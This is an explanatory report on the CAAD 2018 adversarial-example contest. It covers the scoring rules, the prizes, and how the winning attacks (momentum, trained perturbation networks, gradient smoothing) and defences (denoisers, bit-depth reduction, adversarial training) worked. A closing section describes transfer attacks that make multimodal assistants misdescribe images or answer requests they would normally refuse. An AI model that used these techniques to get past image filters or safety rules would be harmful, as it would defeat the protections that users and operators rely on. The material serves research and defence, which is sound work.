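| | NIPS 2017 competition | CAAD 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation limit | 4, 8, 12 or 16, drawn at random for each batch | 32 for every image |
| Time allowed | 500 seconds for 100 images | 1,000 seconds for 1,000 images |
| Graphics processor | Nvidia Tesla K80 | Nvidia Tesla P100 |
| Earlier entrants' code | None, as this was the first contest | Public |
| Defence score | Average over all attacks | All-or-nothing |

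A limit of 32 lets a pixel value change by up to an eighth of the full range in either direction. People can often see the change as a texture over the picture, but they can still tell what the picture shows. The higher limit helped the attackers a great deal. In *CAAD 2018*, a report from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018) tested their attack on a classifier it had not used in training. The success rate rose steeply with the limit and reached about 99%.

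Fixing the limit also let both sides prepare for a single value. In 2017 a program received the limit only when it ran, so it had to handle four possible limits. The team ysharma1126, led by Sharma, built its CAAD defence around a limit of 32.

The time limit fell from five seconds per image to one, which made attacking harder, although the faster P100 processor made up part of the difference. Sharma and colleagues tried the attack that had won TSAIL the non-targeted track in 2017, but had to cut it from ten steps per image to seven to finish in time. That version came seventh in a development round, a trial run before the final. A team that only resubmitted the previous year's best attack could therefore expect a respectable place but no prize.

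Everyone could start from that attack because the NIPS 2017 competition had required entrants to publish their code, which made it easier for outsiders to enter. NorthwestSec lacked the time and resources to develop its own methods for CAAD's live event in August, so it tested and combined public ones. For the online contest it adapted the attack of toshi_k, who had come fifth in 2017, according to a Chinese blogger's summary of the team's report, *[读论文]CAAD-2018 Targeted Attack方向季军技术报告*. NorthwestSec won prizes in both attack tracks.

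Google had released several adversarially trained classifiers, and many teams built their defences on them because training one from scratch took a great deal of computing power. This put defenders at a disadvantage, since attackers could download the same classifiers and practise on them. The rules made the contest black-box, but an attacker who correctly guessed which classifier a defence was built on was partly working in the white-box setting.

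NIPS held another contest in 2018 with a different design. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Untargeted Attack Track* (2018) let an attack program query each model up to 1,000 times per image, and scored the attack by how small a change it needed to cause a wrong answer. According to TJUMM, a group that entered, the organisers also pitted the entries against each other continuously. CAAD gave the attack program one attempt and no feedback, and measured only whether it could cause a wrong answer while keeping the change within a limit of 32.

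### All-or-nothing

Sharma and colleagues listed the perturbation limit and the computing budget as the relevant differences from 2017. Xie and colleagues described a further one, which they named "all-or-nothing". An image counted as correct only if the defence correctly labelled every attacker's version of it. In the notation above, the sum over the attacks becomes a product:

score(d) = (1 / N) Σₖ ∏_{a ∈ A} [d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ]

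The product is 1 if every bracket is 1, and 0 otherwise. A defence that correctly labelled 47 versions of a photograph but mislabelled the 48th therefore scored 0 for that photograph.

Suppose a defence faces 48 attackers on 1,000 photographs and is right 98% of the time against each. Its average score is 98%, with 20 mistakes per attacker. Its all-or-nothing score, the share of photographs it gets right against every attacker, depends on how much those mistakes overlap. If all 48 attackers fool it on the same 20 photographs, it scores 98%. If the mistakes are independent, it scores about 38% (0.98^48). If no two attackers fool it on the same photograph, it gets 960 photographs wrong at least once and scores 4%.

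This rule favours a defence that holds up against every attack over one that does very well against most and badly against a few. The 2017 contest averaged scores across attacks, so a defence that failed completely against one of the 145 attacks lost only 0.7 percentage points. After that contest, Kurakin and colleagues calculated how each defence had done against its worst attack. TSAIL's winning defence averaged 95.3%, but it labelled only 11.8% of the images correctly against its worst attack. The best worst-case result, 53.6%, came from the defence that placed 24th.

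Under the later all-or-nothing rule, a defence can never score higher than it does against its strongest attacker, so TSAIL's entry could not have scored more than 11.8%. Xie and colleagues tested it against the five best attacks of 2017, with the limit on changes raised to 32, and it scored 0.04%. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the 2017 teams had prepared for changes of at most 16. But Xie and colleagues had also trained their networks on changes of up to 16, and those networks scored between 43.1% and 49.5% in the same test.

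All-or-nothing scoring suits a security contest because it gives the success rate of an attacker who has all 48 programs and tries them in turn until one works, which is how Wang Qi's conventional hackers would behave. It overstates the success of an attacker who has only one try or cannot tell whether an attempt has worked.

A defence that loses to a single strong attack can also get the same score as one that loses a little to every attacker, although the first might need only one fix. The score also depends on the number of attackers, because adding one can lower a defence's score but never raise it. A score of 50.6% against 48 attackers is therefore not comparable with a score against five, or with one from a later year.

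If the winning defence's errors were independent, its score of 50.6% would mean that it was right about 98.6% of the time against each attacker. The errors were probably not independent, because some photographs are hard for a network whether or not anyone has altered them. A network of similar design that Xie and colleagues trained adversarially correctly labelled 65.3% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 79.1% for the same design after normal training. CAAD's photographs may have been easier than those, so it is unclear from the score alone how many of the winner's failures the attackers caused.

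Ysharma1126 submitted a defence because it held up better against strong attacks, although it correctly classified only 85.1% of the unaltered development images, compared with about 97% for a standard classifier. The lower accuracy matters to a company whose product mostly processes unaltered images, but CAAD did not score it directly.

The rule also favoured teams that entered both an attack and a defence. An attack that beat every defence would have reduced every score to zero, and only the team that wrote it could have prepared for it. Ysharma1126 knew that its non-targeted attack mostly made classifiers label images "jigsaw puzzle", so it programmed its defence to return the second-ranked label whenever "jigsaw puzzle" ranked first. This raised the defence's accuracy against the team's own attack from 23.8% to 42.0%, though Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that the improvement was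 possible only with perfect knowledge of the attack.

### Places and prizes

GeekPwn published the top five in each track in November 2018:

| Place | Prize | Non-targeted attack | Targeted attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,000 | ysharma1126 | ysharma1126 | FAIR & JHU |
| 2 | $9,000 | Labmem2018 | TSAIL | TSAIL |
| 3 | $6,000 | TSAIL | NorthwestSec | ysharma1126 |
| 4 | $1,000 | NorthwestSec | Teaflow | dlight |
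| 5 | $1,000 | Teaflow | RNG | Kunlin |

The team Ysharma1126 won overall. Its members were Yash Sharma, then a research intern at Borealis AI, the data scientist Tien-Dung Le, and Moustafa Alzantot, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose genetic algorithm for fooling a speech model came before the Berkeley one. The FAIR & JHU team came from Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University. Its leading member, Cihang Xie, had come second in the 2017 defence track with a different team.

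GeekPwn published rankings without scores. The defence track's figures come from the winners, who reported 50.6% for their own entry and 40.8% for the runner-up, which GeekPwn's list identifies as TSAIL. Every other defence scored under 10%, including the one that won Ysharma1126 $6,000, and many scored under 1%. In Ysharma1126's own tests, the defence had classified 44.2% of images correctly against a version of TSAIL's 2017 attack and 42.0% against the team's own attack, so most of the drop came from having to withstand all 48 attacks on the same photograph. With scores this low, the order of the teams below second place may have depended on a few photographs.

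GeekPwn also wrote that ysharma1126 won $38,000 "in addition", as special awards, but this is almost certainly the same money as the team's three track prizes, two of $16,000 and one of $6,000, which also total $38,000. The headline of the same release gives $38,000 as the best team's winnings, and paying that amount twice would have brought the total to $137,000, from a fund of $100,000. The track prizes in the table total $99,000, and GeekPwn did not explain the remaining $1,000.

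### Who came second?

Dong and colleagues write that they won second place in the non-targeted track with an entry under the name Hooin Zira and third place with another under the name DLight, but GeekPwn lists Labmem2018 second and TSAIL third.

The two names given for second place, "Hooin" and "Labmem", probably belong to the same team. Both look like references to *Steins;Gate*, a Japanese visual novel whose hero calls himself Hououin Kyouma and his friends "lab mems". The USTC team may well have used one name for its entry and the other for its registration.

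Third place is harder to explain. GeekPwn's list includes a team called dlight, but in fourth place in the defence track, and the members it names came from the AI company SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. One member appears twice, with different descriptions, so GeekPwn may have confused two teams. Alternatively, the organisers may have allowed each group only one prize per track, removed the lower of the two USTC entries and moved TSAIL up from fourth, but this is a guess. Other teams' accounts of their own places agree with GeekPwn's list. NorthwestSec reported coming third in the targeted track and fourth in the non-targeted one, and ysharma1126 reported first, first and third in its published code, *caad 18*.

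### A judge with a team in the contest

TSAIL won a prize in every track, for a total of $24,000. GeekPwn named Zhu Jun as the team's instructor, and TechNode had listed him among the advisers and judges five months earlier. A judge who teaches a competing team has a conflict of interest, and neither GeekPwn's announcement of the results nor TechNode's article mentions whether he stepped aside from any decision.

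The organisers scored entries by running the programs and counting labels, which limited the judges' influence because no one had to form an opinion of an entry. A panel could still have influenced the result by setting the limits, choosing the photographs, or ruling on crashed programs and double entries. TSAIL's results give no sign of favouritism, since the group won none of the tracks in 2018 after winning all three in 2017, when Google Brain ran the contest. Anyone can test the attacks and defences with released code, but recalculating the ranking would require the secret photographs and every team's program.

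## How the winning attacks of 2018 worked

The teams that described their CAAD 2018 attacks all built on existing public methods, most of them from the NIPS 2017 competition. The team ysharma1126 won the non-targeted track by reusing a network trained before the contest, and won the targeted track by changing how TSAIL's 2017 attack handled its gradient. Both ideas made better use of the one second of computing that the rules allowed per image, and produced images that were better at fooling a classifier the attack had never used.

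### Momentum

An attack on an unknown classifier can fail in two ways. The fast gradient sign method takes one large step, relying on the loss to keep rising in the same direction all the way to the perturbation limit. For large changes it often doesn't, so the image may not even fool the classifier whose gradient the attacker used. An iterative attack nearly always fools that classifier, but partly by exploiting quirks that other classifiers don't share, so its images transfer less well.

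Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, described TSAIL's way around this problem. Their attack keeps a running total of the gradients and follows the total instead of the latest gradient:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇ₓJ(x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}), with α = ε / T

Here t counts the steps, T is the number of steps, and α is the size of each step, set so that T steps together cannot exceed the limit ε. The expression ‖…‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The researchers had noticed that gradients varied in size from one step to the next, so they divided by this sum to put every step on the same scale. μ controls how quickly old gradients fade. When μ is 0, the method is an ordinary iterative attack. TSAIL used 1, which keeps every earlier gradient at full weight.

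Suppose the gradient at one pixel value is +3, +2, −1 and +4 over four steps. An ordinary iterative attack raises the value twice, lowers it once and raises it again. The momentum attack follows the sign of the running total, which is 3, 5, 4 and 8, so it raises the value at every step, even at the third.

The researchers made images with Inception-v3, then tested them on that classifier and others. An attack that took one large step fooled Inception-v3 72.3% of the time, and the two iterative attacks, with and without momentum, fooled it every time. Against Inception-v4, which the researchers had not used to make the images, the one-step attack succeeded 28.2% of the time, ordinary iteration 22.8% and iteration with momentum 48.8%. Against the strongest adversarially trained classifier in the test, the momentum attack succeeded only 7.8% of the time.

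TSAIL's answer was to attack several classifiers at once, on the reasoning that a change which fools all of them is more likely to fool another. The attack combines their logits, the raw scores that a classifier calculates before it converts them into probabilities:

l(x) = Σₖ wₖ · lₖ(x)

Here lₖ is the list of logits from classifier k, and wₖ is that classifier's weight. The attacker then treats the combination as one large classifier and follows its gradient. TSAIL also tried averaging the probabilities or the losses instead, but found that averaging the logits worked best.

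For the 2017 non-targeted track, TSAIL used eight classifiers, four of them adversarially trained, and ten steps. Each step required a gradient calculation for each classifier, so each image took 80. Kurakin and colleagues reported that the median batch of 100 images took 423 seconds, or 4.2 seconds per image, on the K80 processor used that year.

To meet CAAD's limit of one second per image, Sharma and colleagues, who competed as ysharma1126, could drop either classifiers or steps. They kept all eight classifiers, because these made the images transfer, and cut the steps to seven, which left 56 calculations per image. By TSAIL's formula, the steps were also larger, at about 4.6 each for seven steps to a limit of 32, compared with 1.6 for ten steps to a limit of 16. Placing seventh in a trial round with this attack convinced the team that it needed a different method.

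### A network trained in advance

The time limit applied only while an attack was running, and entrants could spend as long as they liked preparing. An adversarial transformation network moves nearly all of the work into the preparation. It is a neural network that takes an image as input and produces a perturbation for it, and the attacker adds the two together:

x_adv = clip(x + a(x; θ))

Here a is the network, θ stands for its internal settings, and "clip" keeps pixel values within their valid range. Baluja and Fischer proposed such networks in 2017. The Japanese company Preferred Networks trained a much larger one for the NIPS 2017 competition, where its team, iwiwi, came fourth in the non-targeted track.

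Akiba described the training in *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition*. The attack network alters an image, and an existing classifier labels the result. The program then calculates how each pixel affected the classifier's loss and passes this information back through the attack network, adjusting it so that its next perturbation raises the loss more. The classifier never changes. In effect, the attack network learns a general rule from many photographs and then applies it, whereas the momentum attack solves a new problem for each photograph.

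The team strengthened iwiwi's network in three ways. It trained the network against eight classifiers together. It gave the network 13 separate outputs, one for each perturbation limit from 4 to 16. It also fed the network a "gradient hint", the gradient of one strong classifier for the input image. The training ran on 128 graphics processors, which few entrants could have afforded.

The finished network took a median of 76 seconds to process 100 images in 2017, so it would have met CAAD's limit of one second per image even on the older processor. Akiba attributed this speed to the attack only calculating forwards. This is a slight simplification, because the gradient hint requires one backward calculation, compared with 80 for the momentum method.

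Akiba also described the images' odd appearance. The perturbation cancelled fine texture, such as the panda's fur, and added patterns like the edges of jigsaw pieces, which is why so many classifiers labelled the images "jigsaw puzzle". The network was trained only to raise the classifiers' loss, and this pattern turned out to do so on many pictures.

The team published its trained network for anyone to download, according to iwiwi's *nips17 adversarial attack*. Sharma and colleagues did not name the source of the network they used in 2018, but it was almost certainly this one. They described iwiwi's network in detail, used one trained for limits of up to 16, and wrote that they lacked the resources to train their own for the targeted track.

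Their own contribution was to double the network's output, which was made for a limit of 16, to use all of CAAD's limit of 32. This works for a non-targeted attack because any wrong label counts as a success, and a larger change in a harmful direction generally does more harm. Doubling is riskier in a targeted attack, where the classifier has to choose one particular label and a larger change can overshoot it.

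The team tested the doubled network and the seven-step momentum attack on the 1,000 development images. The test models included two standard classifiers, an adversarially trained one, the two best defences of 2017 and two of the team's own defences. The team's "2 MSB" defence keeps only the two most significant bits of each pixel value, and its "Dropout" defence deletes random pixels and fills them in from their neighbours.

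| Test model | Did the attacks use its component classifiers? | Wrong on unaltered images | Wrong after momentum | Wrong after doubled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Yes | 3.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | Yes | 3.5% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| NASNet | No | 1.9% | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2017 winner (TSAIL's denoiser) | 2 of 4 | 1.7% | 69.9% | 100% |
| 2017 runner-up (random resizing) | Yes | 2.9% | 71.5% | 99.9% |
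| 2 MSB | 4 of 5 | 10.7% | 60.4% | 98.0% |
| Dropout | 1 of 2 | 22.2% | 60.8% | 66.7% |

The network did at least as well as momentum in every row, and much better against the defences that process an image before classifying it. The result against Dropout is weaker than it looks, because that defence mislabelled 22.2% of the unaltered images.

The column on component classifiers shows that most of the test models contained classifiers used to train the attack, so a high success rate against them only partly reflects transfer. NASNet is the clearest test of transfer, and the network fooled it on every image. But NASNet had no defence, and the momentum method already fooled it 92.9% of the time. The table contains no adversarially trained classifier that was wholly new to the attack.

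### The USTC version

The USTC group trained its own networks. Xiaoyi Dong, Zhang and Yu changed the network's training objective and added a step that makes its perturbations more robust. Xiaoyi Dong, the paper's lead author, is a different person from TSAIL's Yinpeng Dong.

Their more successful loss uses the two highest probabilities, P₁ and P₂, that a classifier gives to the altered image:

l = P₁ − P₂ if the top label is still the original one, and P₂ − P₁ otherwise

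Training minimizes l. While the classifier still gives the original label, this narrows that label's lead until another label overtakes it. After that, l is negative, and training widens the wrong label's lead. The network does not have to produce a particular wrong label, and the group did not need the true labels, because the "original" label is the classifier's own answer for the unaltered image.

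To make the attack more robust, the program adds random noise to each altered image during training, before the classifier processes it. The network then learns perturbations that still work when disturbed. The researchers also tried small filter networks in place of noise alone, but plain noise did best.

They trained a network against Inception-v3 alone, with a limit of 16, and tested it on seven other classifiers. The average fooling rate, the share of images whose label changed, was 0.22 for a single gradient step, 0.31 for momentum and 0.90 for the network. Without the noise step, the network reached 0.82.

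The difference was largest against the two adversarially trained classifiers in the test. The momentum attack fooled them at rates of 0.13 and 0.11. The network reached 0.58 and 0.47 without noise, and 0.83 and 0.80 with it. These results are better evidence of transfer than the table above because the network was trained against a single, ordinary classifier. The comparison still favours the network, which had a long training period, while the momentum attack had ten steps.

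A second loss pushed the classifier's internal features for the altered image as far as possible from those for the original. It averaged 0.55. The group had two contest entries: Hooin Zira, which used the probability loss, and DLight, which used the feature loss.

For the contest they trained against ten classifiers at once and capped the loss at −0.9. Once a wrong label led by more than 0.9 on one classifier, that classifier stopped contributing, so training concentrated on the classifiers the network did not yet fool. They reported fooling rates of 0.998 and 0.997 on two classifiers, compared with 0.955 and 0.949 for TSAIL's 2017 entry. Both attacks had used these two classifiers in preparation, so the figures do not measure transfer to unfamiliar classifiers.

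The networks had two clear weaknesses, resizing and small perturbations. In one test, the researchers enlarged each altered image, shrank it to 199 pixels a side and restored it to 299 before classifying it. The network's success rate against Inception-ResNet-v2 fell from 0.93 to 0.34, while momentum's fell from 0.38 to 0.25. On Inception-v3, the classifier it was trained to attack, the network did worse than momentum after the resizing (0.54 against 0.63). It also did poorly at perturbation limits of 2 to 6, and overtook momentum on an unseen classifier only above about 8, so CAAD's limit of 32 suited it very well.

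### Reaching a chosen label

Momentum did much less for targeted attacks. TSAIL's researchers observed no transfer in their targeted tests, so they guessed which public classifiers the defenders would use and attacked those directly, with 20 steps for larger limits and 40 for smaller ones. They won the 2017 targeted track with a score of 40.2%, compared with 78.2% in the non-targeted track.

More computing didn't solve the problem of fooling unfamiliar classifiers. Sharma and colleagues ran TSAIL's targeted attack for 1,000 steps, far more than any contest allowed. It produced the chosen label on 96.4% of images against an adversarially trained classifier it had used to make them, but on only 0.52% against NASNet, a classifier it had not used. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would succeed 0.1% of the time.

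The one-second limit also left time for only about ten steps against five classifiers. One approach was to spend those steps on the classifiers that were hardest to fool. Liu, Zhang and Yu, competing as team RNG and also from USTC, came fifth in the targeted track with this approach, which they describe in *CAAD 2018: Iterative Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2018). Their attack averages the losses of six classifiers instead of their probabilities. Suppose two classifiers give the chosen label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.0001. Averaging the probabilities gives a loss of about 0.70, which looks almost satisfactory. Averaging the losses gives about 4.61, so the attack keeps working on the classifier it has not yet fooled.

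RNG then adds a switch to the update:

x_{t+1} = clip( x_t − α · sign( (1/M) Σₖ δ_{tk} ∇ₓJₖ(x_t, y_target) ) )

M is the number of classifiers, and δ_{tk} is 1 if the attack uses classifier k at step t and 0 otherwise. The attacker can set the δ values beforehand or turn a classifier off once its loss is small enough, which saves time because adversarially trained classifiers need more steps than ordinary ones. The method and its formulas are nearly the same as those the team FatFingers used to come third in the targeted track in 2017, although the RNG paper does not cite FatFingers' account. The RNG paper also gives no success rates against classifiers outside the ensemble, so it is weak evidence that the method transfers.

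The runner-up defence of 2017 randomly resized each image slightly and padded its edges, so that a perturbation fitted to exact pixel positions no longer lined up. One of its designers, Cihang Xie, then used the same idea to make attacks transfer better between models. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, reported an average success rate of 73.0% against the top defences and official baselines of 2017, 6.6 points above the best attack entered that year.

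Ysharma1126 randomly resized and padded the image at every step of TSAIL's targeted attack, so the perturbation had to work on many versions of the picture. After 1,000 steps, the attack reached the chosen label on NASNet in 71.5% of cases. With ten steps, it did so in only 0.86%, and its success rate fell to 17.9% even against the adversarially trained classifier in its own ensemble. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks in 2017, had found that random transformations made targeted attacks much less effective even against classifiers he had used, possibly because he didn't have time to run enough steps.

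Ysharma1126's other change was to blur the gradient. At each step, the program passes the gradient through a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with nearer neighbours counting for more:

ĝ = W ∗ ∇ₓJ(x_t, y_target)

W is the filter, and ∗ means sliding it over the gradient. The attack uses ĝ in place of the raw gradient. Blurring takes very little time because it requires no extra pass through a classifier.

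The following table gives the share of images that reached the chosen label.

| Test model | Momentum, 10 steps | Resizing, 10 steps | Smoothing, 10 steps | Smoothing and resizing, 10 steps | Resizing, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 99.7% | 73.5% | 99.8% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 87.4% | 17.9% | 82.4% | 72.7% | 91.7% |
| NASNet (unseen) | 0.12% | 0.86% | 29.6% | 45.9% | 71.5% |
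| 2017 winner | 0% | 0.05% | 62.9% | 62.0% | 68.9% |
| 2017 runner-up | 0.05% | 17.6% | 45.3% | 58.4% | 90.5% |
| 2 MSB | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 0.15% | not reported |
| Dropout | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.10% | 22.0% |

Smoothing and resizing together raised the rate against NASNet from chance level to 45.9% in the same ten steps. The combination still failed almost completely against the two heavier defences at the bottom of the table.

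The program that won the track differed slightly from the one in the table. The team applied the random resizing at only half the steps, to recover some success against the classifiers in its ensemble. It also replaced Inception-v3 with another adversarially trained classifier, because it guessed that few defenders would submit one as weak as Inception-v3. The paper does not report test results for this final version.

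### Why blurring the gradient helps

Sharma and colleagues hoped that smoothing would favour perturbations that generalise, but the size of the effect surprised them. They wrote that smoothing's effectiveness was "not well-understood" and recommended further study.

toshi-k had already smoothed the gradient in both of his 2017 attack entries, which he described in *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*. He smoothed heavily for non-targeted attacks and saw no loss of accuracy. For targeted attacks he smoothed cautiously, because it sometimes made the results worse. His targeted attack had 14 steps and a limit of at most 16. CAAD's limit was 32, which may be why smoothing helped ysharma1126 so much more, although nobody tested this directly.

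NorthwestSec, which adapted toshi-k's attack, added a random nudge at the end of each step, an idea from Sangxia Huang's entry. According to the Chinese blogger's summary of the team's report, each step runs as follows:

x ← x − α · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓJ) + r

Here r is a small random change. The team used three classifiers and chose its step size by testing against every public defence it could find, including TSAIL's.

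In its recorded talk of August 2018, the team explained why it needed several classifiers. When it made images with only one classifier, that classifier assigned the chosen label about 75% to 89% of the time, but the other two never did. Images made with all three worked on all three, but failed completely against the two best defences of 2017. The team could beat the random-padding defence by including the padding in the gradient calculation, a method ysharma1126 also used to make images transfer to other classifiers.

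NorthwestSec's explanation for smoothing was that adversarially trained classifiers tend to have jagged gradients, with many small dips in the loss that trap an attack. Blurring the gradient removes the dips, and the random nudge lets the attack jump out of any that remain. Ysharma1126's results fit this explanation poorly. If traps were the main obstacle, smoothing should have helped most against the adversarially trained classifier in the ensemble, but the success rate against that classifier fell from 87.4% to 82.4%. The large gains came on models outside the ensemble, including NASNet, which had no adversarial training.

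TSAIL members published a more convincing explanation in 2019. An image classifier of this type responds in nearly the same way when a picture moves by a few pixels, so averaging the gradients for many shifted copies of a picture is almost the same as blurring the gradient of the original. On this view, smoothing makes a perturbation work on many shifted versions at once with little computation, much as random resizing makes it work on many sizes. This would explain why smoothing mainly improves transfer and needs so few steps. It would also explain the large gains against defences that disturb the image, since a smooth perturbation survives a slight shift or blur better than a speckled one.

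### How much depended on the rules

CAAD's time limit affected how the methods ranked, but a criminal trying to get a banned picture past a filter can spend an hour on it. With 1,000 steps, random resizing alone beat the winning ten-step combination on NASNet, 71.5% to 45.9%, and it also did better on the 2017 winner. Sharma and colleagues did not report results for smoothing at 1,000 steps, so their paper doesn't show whether it would help an attacker with more time. Speed does matter to attackers who need to alter very large numbers of images, or video as it plays, and for them the trained network would be useful outside the contest too.

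Doubling the network's output depended on the perturbation limit. The rules allowed perturbations of up to 32 with no penalty for using the full amount, so the best non-targeted strategy was to use as much as possible. An attacker trying to avoid a human moderator's attention would need smaller perturbations, at which USTC's network no longer outperformed the momentum method.

The attackers chose their classifiers partly by guessing which public ones the defenders would use. Companies also build products on public models, so an attacker who can guess which model a product started from has much the same advantage as the entrants did.

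The strongest evidence that the attacks generalised comes from tests on classifiers that the teams had not used to prepare them. The network fooled NASNet on every image, USTC's network fooled two adversarially trained classifiers about 80% of the time after training against an ordinary one, and the smoothed targeted attack made NASNet output the chosen label in nearly half of cases. The teams chose and ran all of these tests themselves. CAAD's final round was an independent test because entrants could not see the defences in advance, but GeekPwn published only the ranking.

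### Transfer attacks in 2025 and 2026

Transfer is still a standard way to attack a model whose internals are secret. Researchers routinely compare new image attacks with momentum iteration. Other techniques from 2018 are also still common, including the use of several substitute models, random changes to the image's size or position, and smoothing. Targeted transfer, which barely existed in 2017, has become much more reliable.

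The most important targets are now models that take both images and text, such as assistants that answer questions about a photograph. Because these models don't choose from a fixed list of 1,000 labels, attackers often use public image encoders, which are programs that turn a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. They alter a photograph until several encoders give it nearly the same numbers as a different picture, then submit it to a commercial assistant. Research published in 2025 found that leading commercial models often described the wrong picture, sometimes in a large majority of tests. The rates vary widely between models and depend on how closely the description must match the attacker's chosen picture to count as a success.

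Making an assistant misdescribe a photograph is easier than making it break its safety rules. Researchers have produced images that cause a particular open model to answer requests it would normally refuse, but in published tests these images have worked poorly on other models. Companies also replace their models every few months and add separate filters, so a success rate measured in 2025 may not hold for a product on sale in late 2026.

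## How the winning defences of 2018 worked, and how they held up

The FAIR & JHU team won CAAD's defence track with a classifier trained only on attacked photographs. It scored 50.6%, compared with 40.8% for TSAIL and under 10% for every other team. Xie and colleagues, who built the classifier, did not describe TSAIL's method.

In 2017 most teams kept an existing classifier and tried to clean each picture before classifying it. TSAIL won that year's defence track with this approach, but its defence failed under CAAD's rules.

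### Cleaning the picture

TSAIL's 2017 entry ran each photograph through a denoiser, a neural network that removes noise from images. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, explained how the group developed it. They first trained a denoiser to restore the original pixels, using the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖

Here x is the original photograph, x̂ is the cleaned one, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The denoiser removed much of the perturbation but gave little protection. In a test with changes of up to 16, Inception-v3 labelled 14.4% of the attacked images correctly without the denoiser and 13.8% with it.

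The researchers then measured the remaining disturbance at each layer of the classifier. It grew from layer to layer, and by the top layer it was almost as large as if nobody had cleaned the picture. They therefore compared the classifier's responses instead of the pixels:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

f_l(x) is the output of the classifier's layer l for the image x, and l is a layer near the top. Training with this loss adjusts the denoiser until the classifier responds to the cleaned picture much as it does to the original. In the same test, accuracy rose to 69.2%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by only half a point, from 76.7% to 76.2%.

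The cleaned pictures contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. The denoiser removed part of the perturbation and added a pattern of its own that made the picture easier to classify. The group trained it on 30,000 photographs, while the adversarially trained classifier used for comparison had required 1.2 million.

For the contest, TSAIL trained its denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, all with a perturbation limit of 16. It made a separate denoiser for each of four public classifiers and averaged the classifiers' logits.

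A denoiser trained on particular attacks may not undo a different one. TSAIL's defence scored 0.04% in Xie and colleagues' all-or-nothing test, mainly because of two attacks, iwiwi's trained network and toshi-k's attack, which smoothed its gradients. Without these two, the defence scored 13.4%. Iwiwi's attack was an adversarial transformation network, and Liao and colleagues had suggested that adding images from such networks to the training set would probably improve the denoiser.

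The defence was also weak against an attacker who knew about it. Liao and colleagues called some of their tests white-box, but the attacks in those tests used the classifier's gradient and ignored the denoiser. They acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word. An attacker with a copy of the denoiser can treat it as extra layers of the classifier and calculate the gradient through both. Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini showed in 2018 that the defence failed in the white-box setting.

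A classifier can still mislabel most images after most of a perturbation has been removed. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) assumed that the defender knew the exact perturbation, which no real defender does, and deleted a random share of it. Their classifier labelled 79% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 11% after a one-step attack with a limit of 8. Deleting half of the perturbation made almost no difference, and deleting 80% raised accuracy to only 17%.

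This is less surprising given the simplified model of the panda, in which an aligned change moved the classifier's score about 518 times as far as random noise did. Deleting four-fifths of the changes would still leave a shift about 100 times as large as the noise. A trained denoiser can choose what to delete better than a random process can, so the experiment does not rule out cleaning as a defence.

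### Two bits per pixel value

Ysharma1126, which came third, cleaned the picture much more crudely. Each pixel value normally has eight binary digits, or bits. The two most significant bits show which quarter of the range the value is in: 0–63, 64–127, 128–191 or 192–255. The team's defence kept only these two bits and passed the result to the five adversarially trained classifiers that Google had released.

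Keeping only the top two bits of each pixel value can enlarge a perturbation. Sharma and colleagues wrongly reasoned that because the defender knew the limit was 32, this step "will remove the perturbation". If an attacker adds 32 to a pixel value of 100, the result is 132, which moves the pixel from the second quarter of the range to the third. Discarding the lower bits then turns 100 into 64 and 132 into 128, so the defence increases the change from 32 to 64.

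Every value from 32 to 223, three-quarters of all possible values, is close enough to a boundary for the attacker to push it across. Only the darkest values, 0 to 31, and the brightest, 224 to 255, are safe.

The defence does make the attack harder, because a change of 32 can move most pixel values across a boundary in only one direction. A value of 100 can rise into the third quarter of the range but cannot fall into the first. If pixel values were spread evenly, 37.5% of them would cross a boundary when pushed in the direction the attacker wanted. Each of those would move by 64 and the rest would not move, so the average shift would be 24, about three-quarters of the attack's original strength of 32. Pixel values in real photographs are not spread so evenly, but the calculation shows why discarding bits could not remove the perturbation.

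The team's own tests had already contradicted the claim. The two-bit defence labelled only 2.0% of images correctly when attacked by the trained network that won the team the non-targeted track. Sharma and colleagues then added the patch that rejects the answer "jigsaw puzzle", along with mild random noise on each input, which they hoped would disrupt the attacker's pattern. Together these raised accuracy against the network to 42.0%.

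The patch had no effect on the momentum attack. It also makes the defence mislabel any real photograph of a jigsaw puzzle that it initially recognises. This barely lowers overall accuracy, because jigsaw puzzles are only one of 1,000 categories, but the patch protects only against attacks that produce that label.

### Training on the attacks

Xie and colleagues left the picture alone and trained the classifier to withstand attacks. Researchers usually write adversarial training as a problem with two parts:

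min_θ E [ max_δ J(x + δ, y; θ) ], where no value in δ exceeds ε

θ stands for the classifier's internal settings, δ is the perturbation, and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner part searches for the perturbation that makes the loss J as large as possible. The outer part adjusts the classifier to make that worst loss small. In practice, the program attacks a batch of pictures, updates the classifier once on the results, and repeats with the next batch.

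Training works better when the program solves the inner part well, but that takes a lot of computation. Liao and colleagues wrote in 2017 that practical adversarial training on ImageNet used only the one-step fast gradient sign method. Xie and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and, after each one, moves any pixel value past the limit back to it. Their attack took 30 steps of size 1 with a limit of 16, and tried to make the classifier give each picture a randomly chosen wrong label. In 80% of batches, the attack began from a random point within the limit, so that the classifier would not learn to resist only attacks that begin from the original picture.

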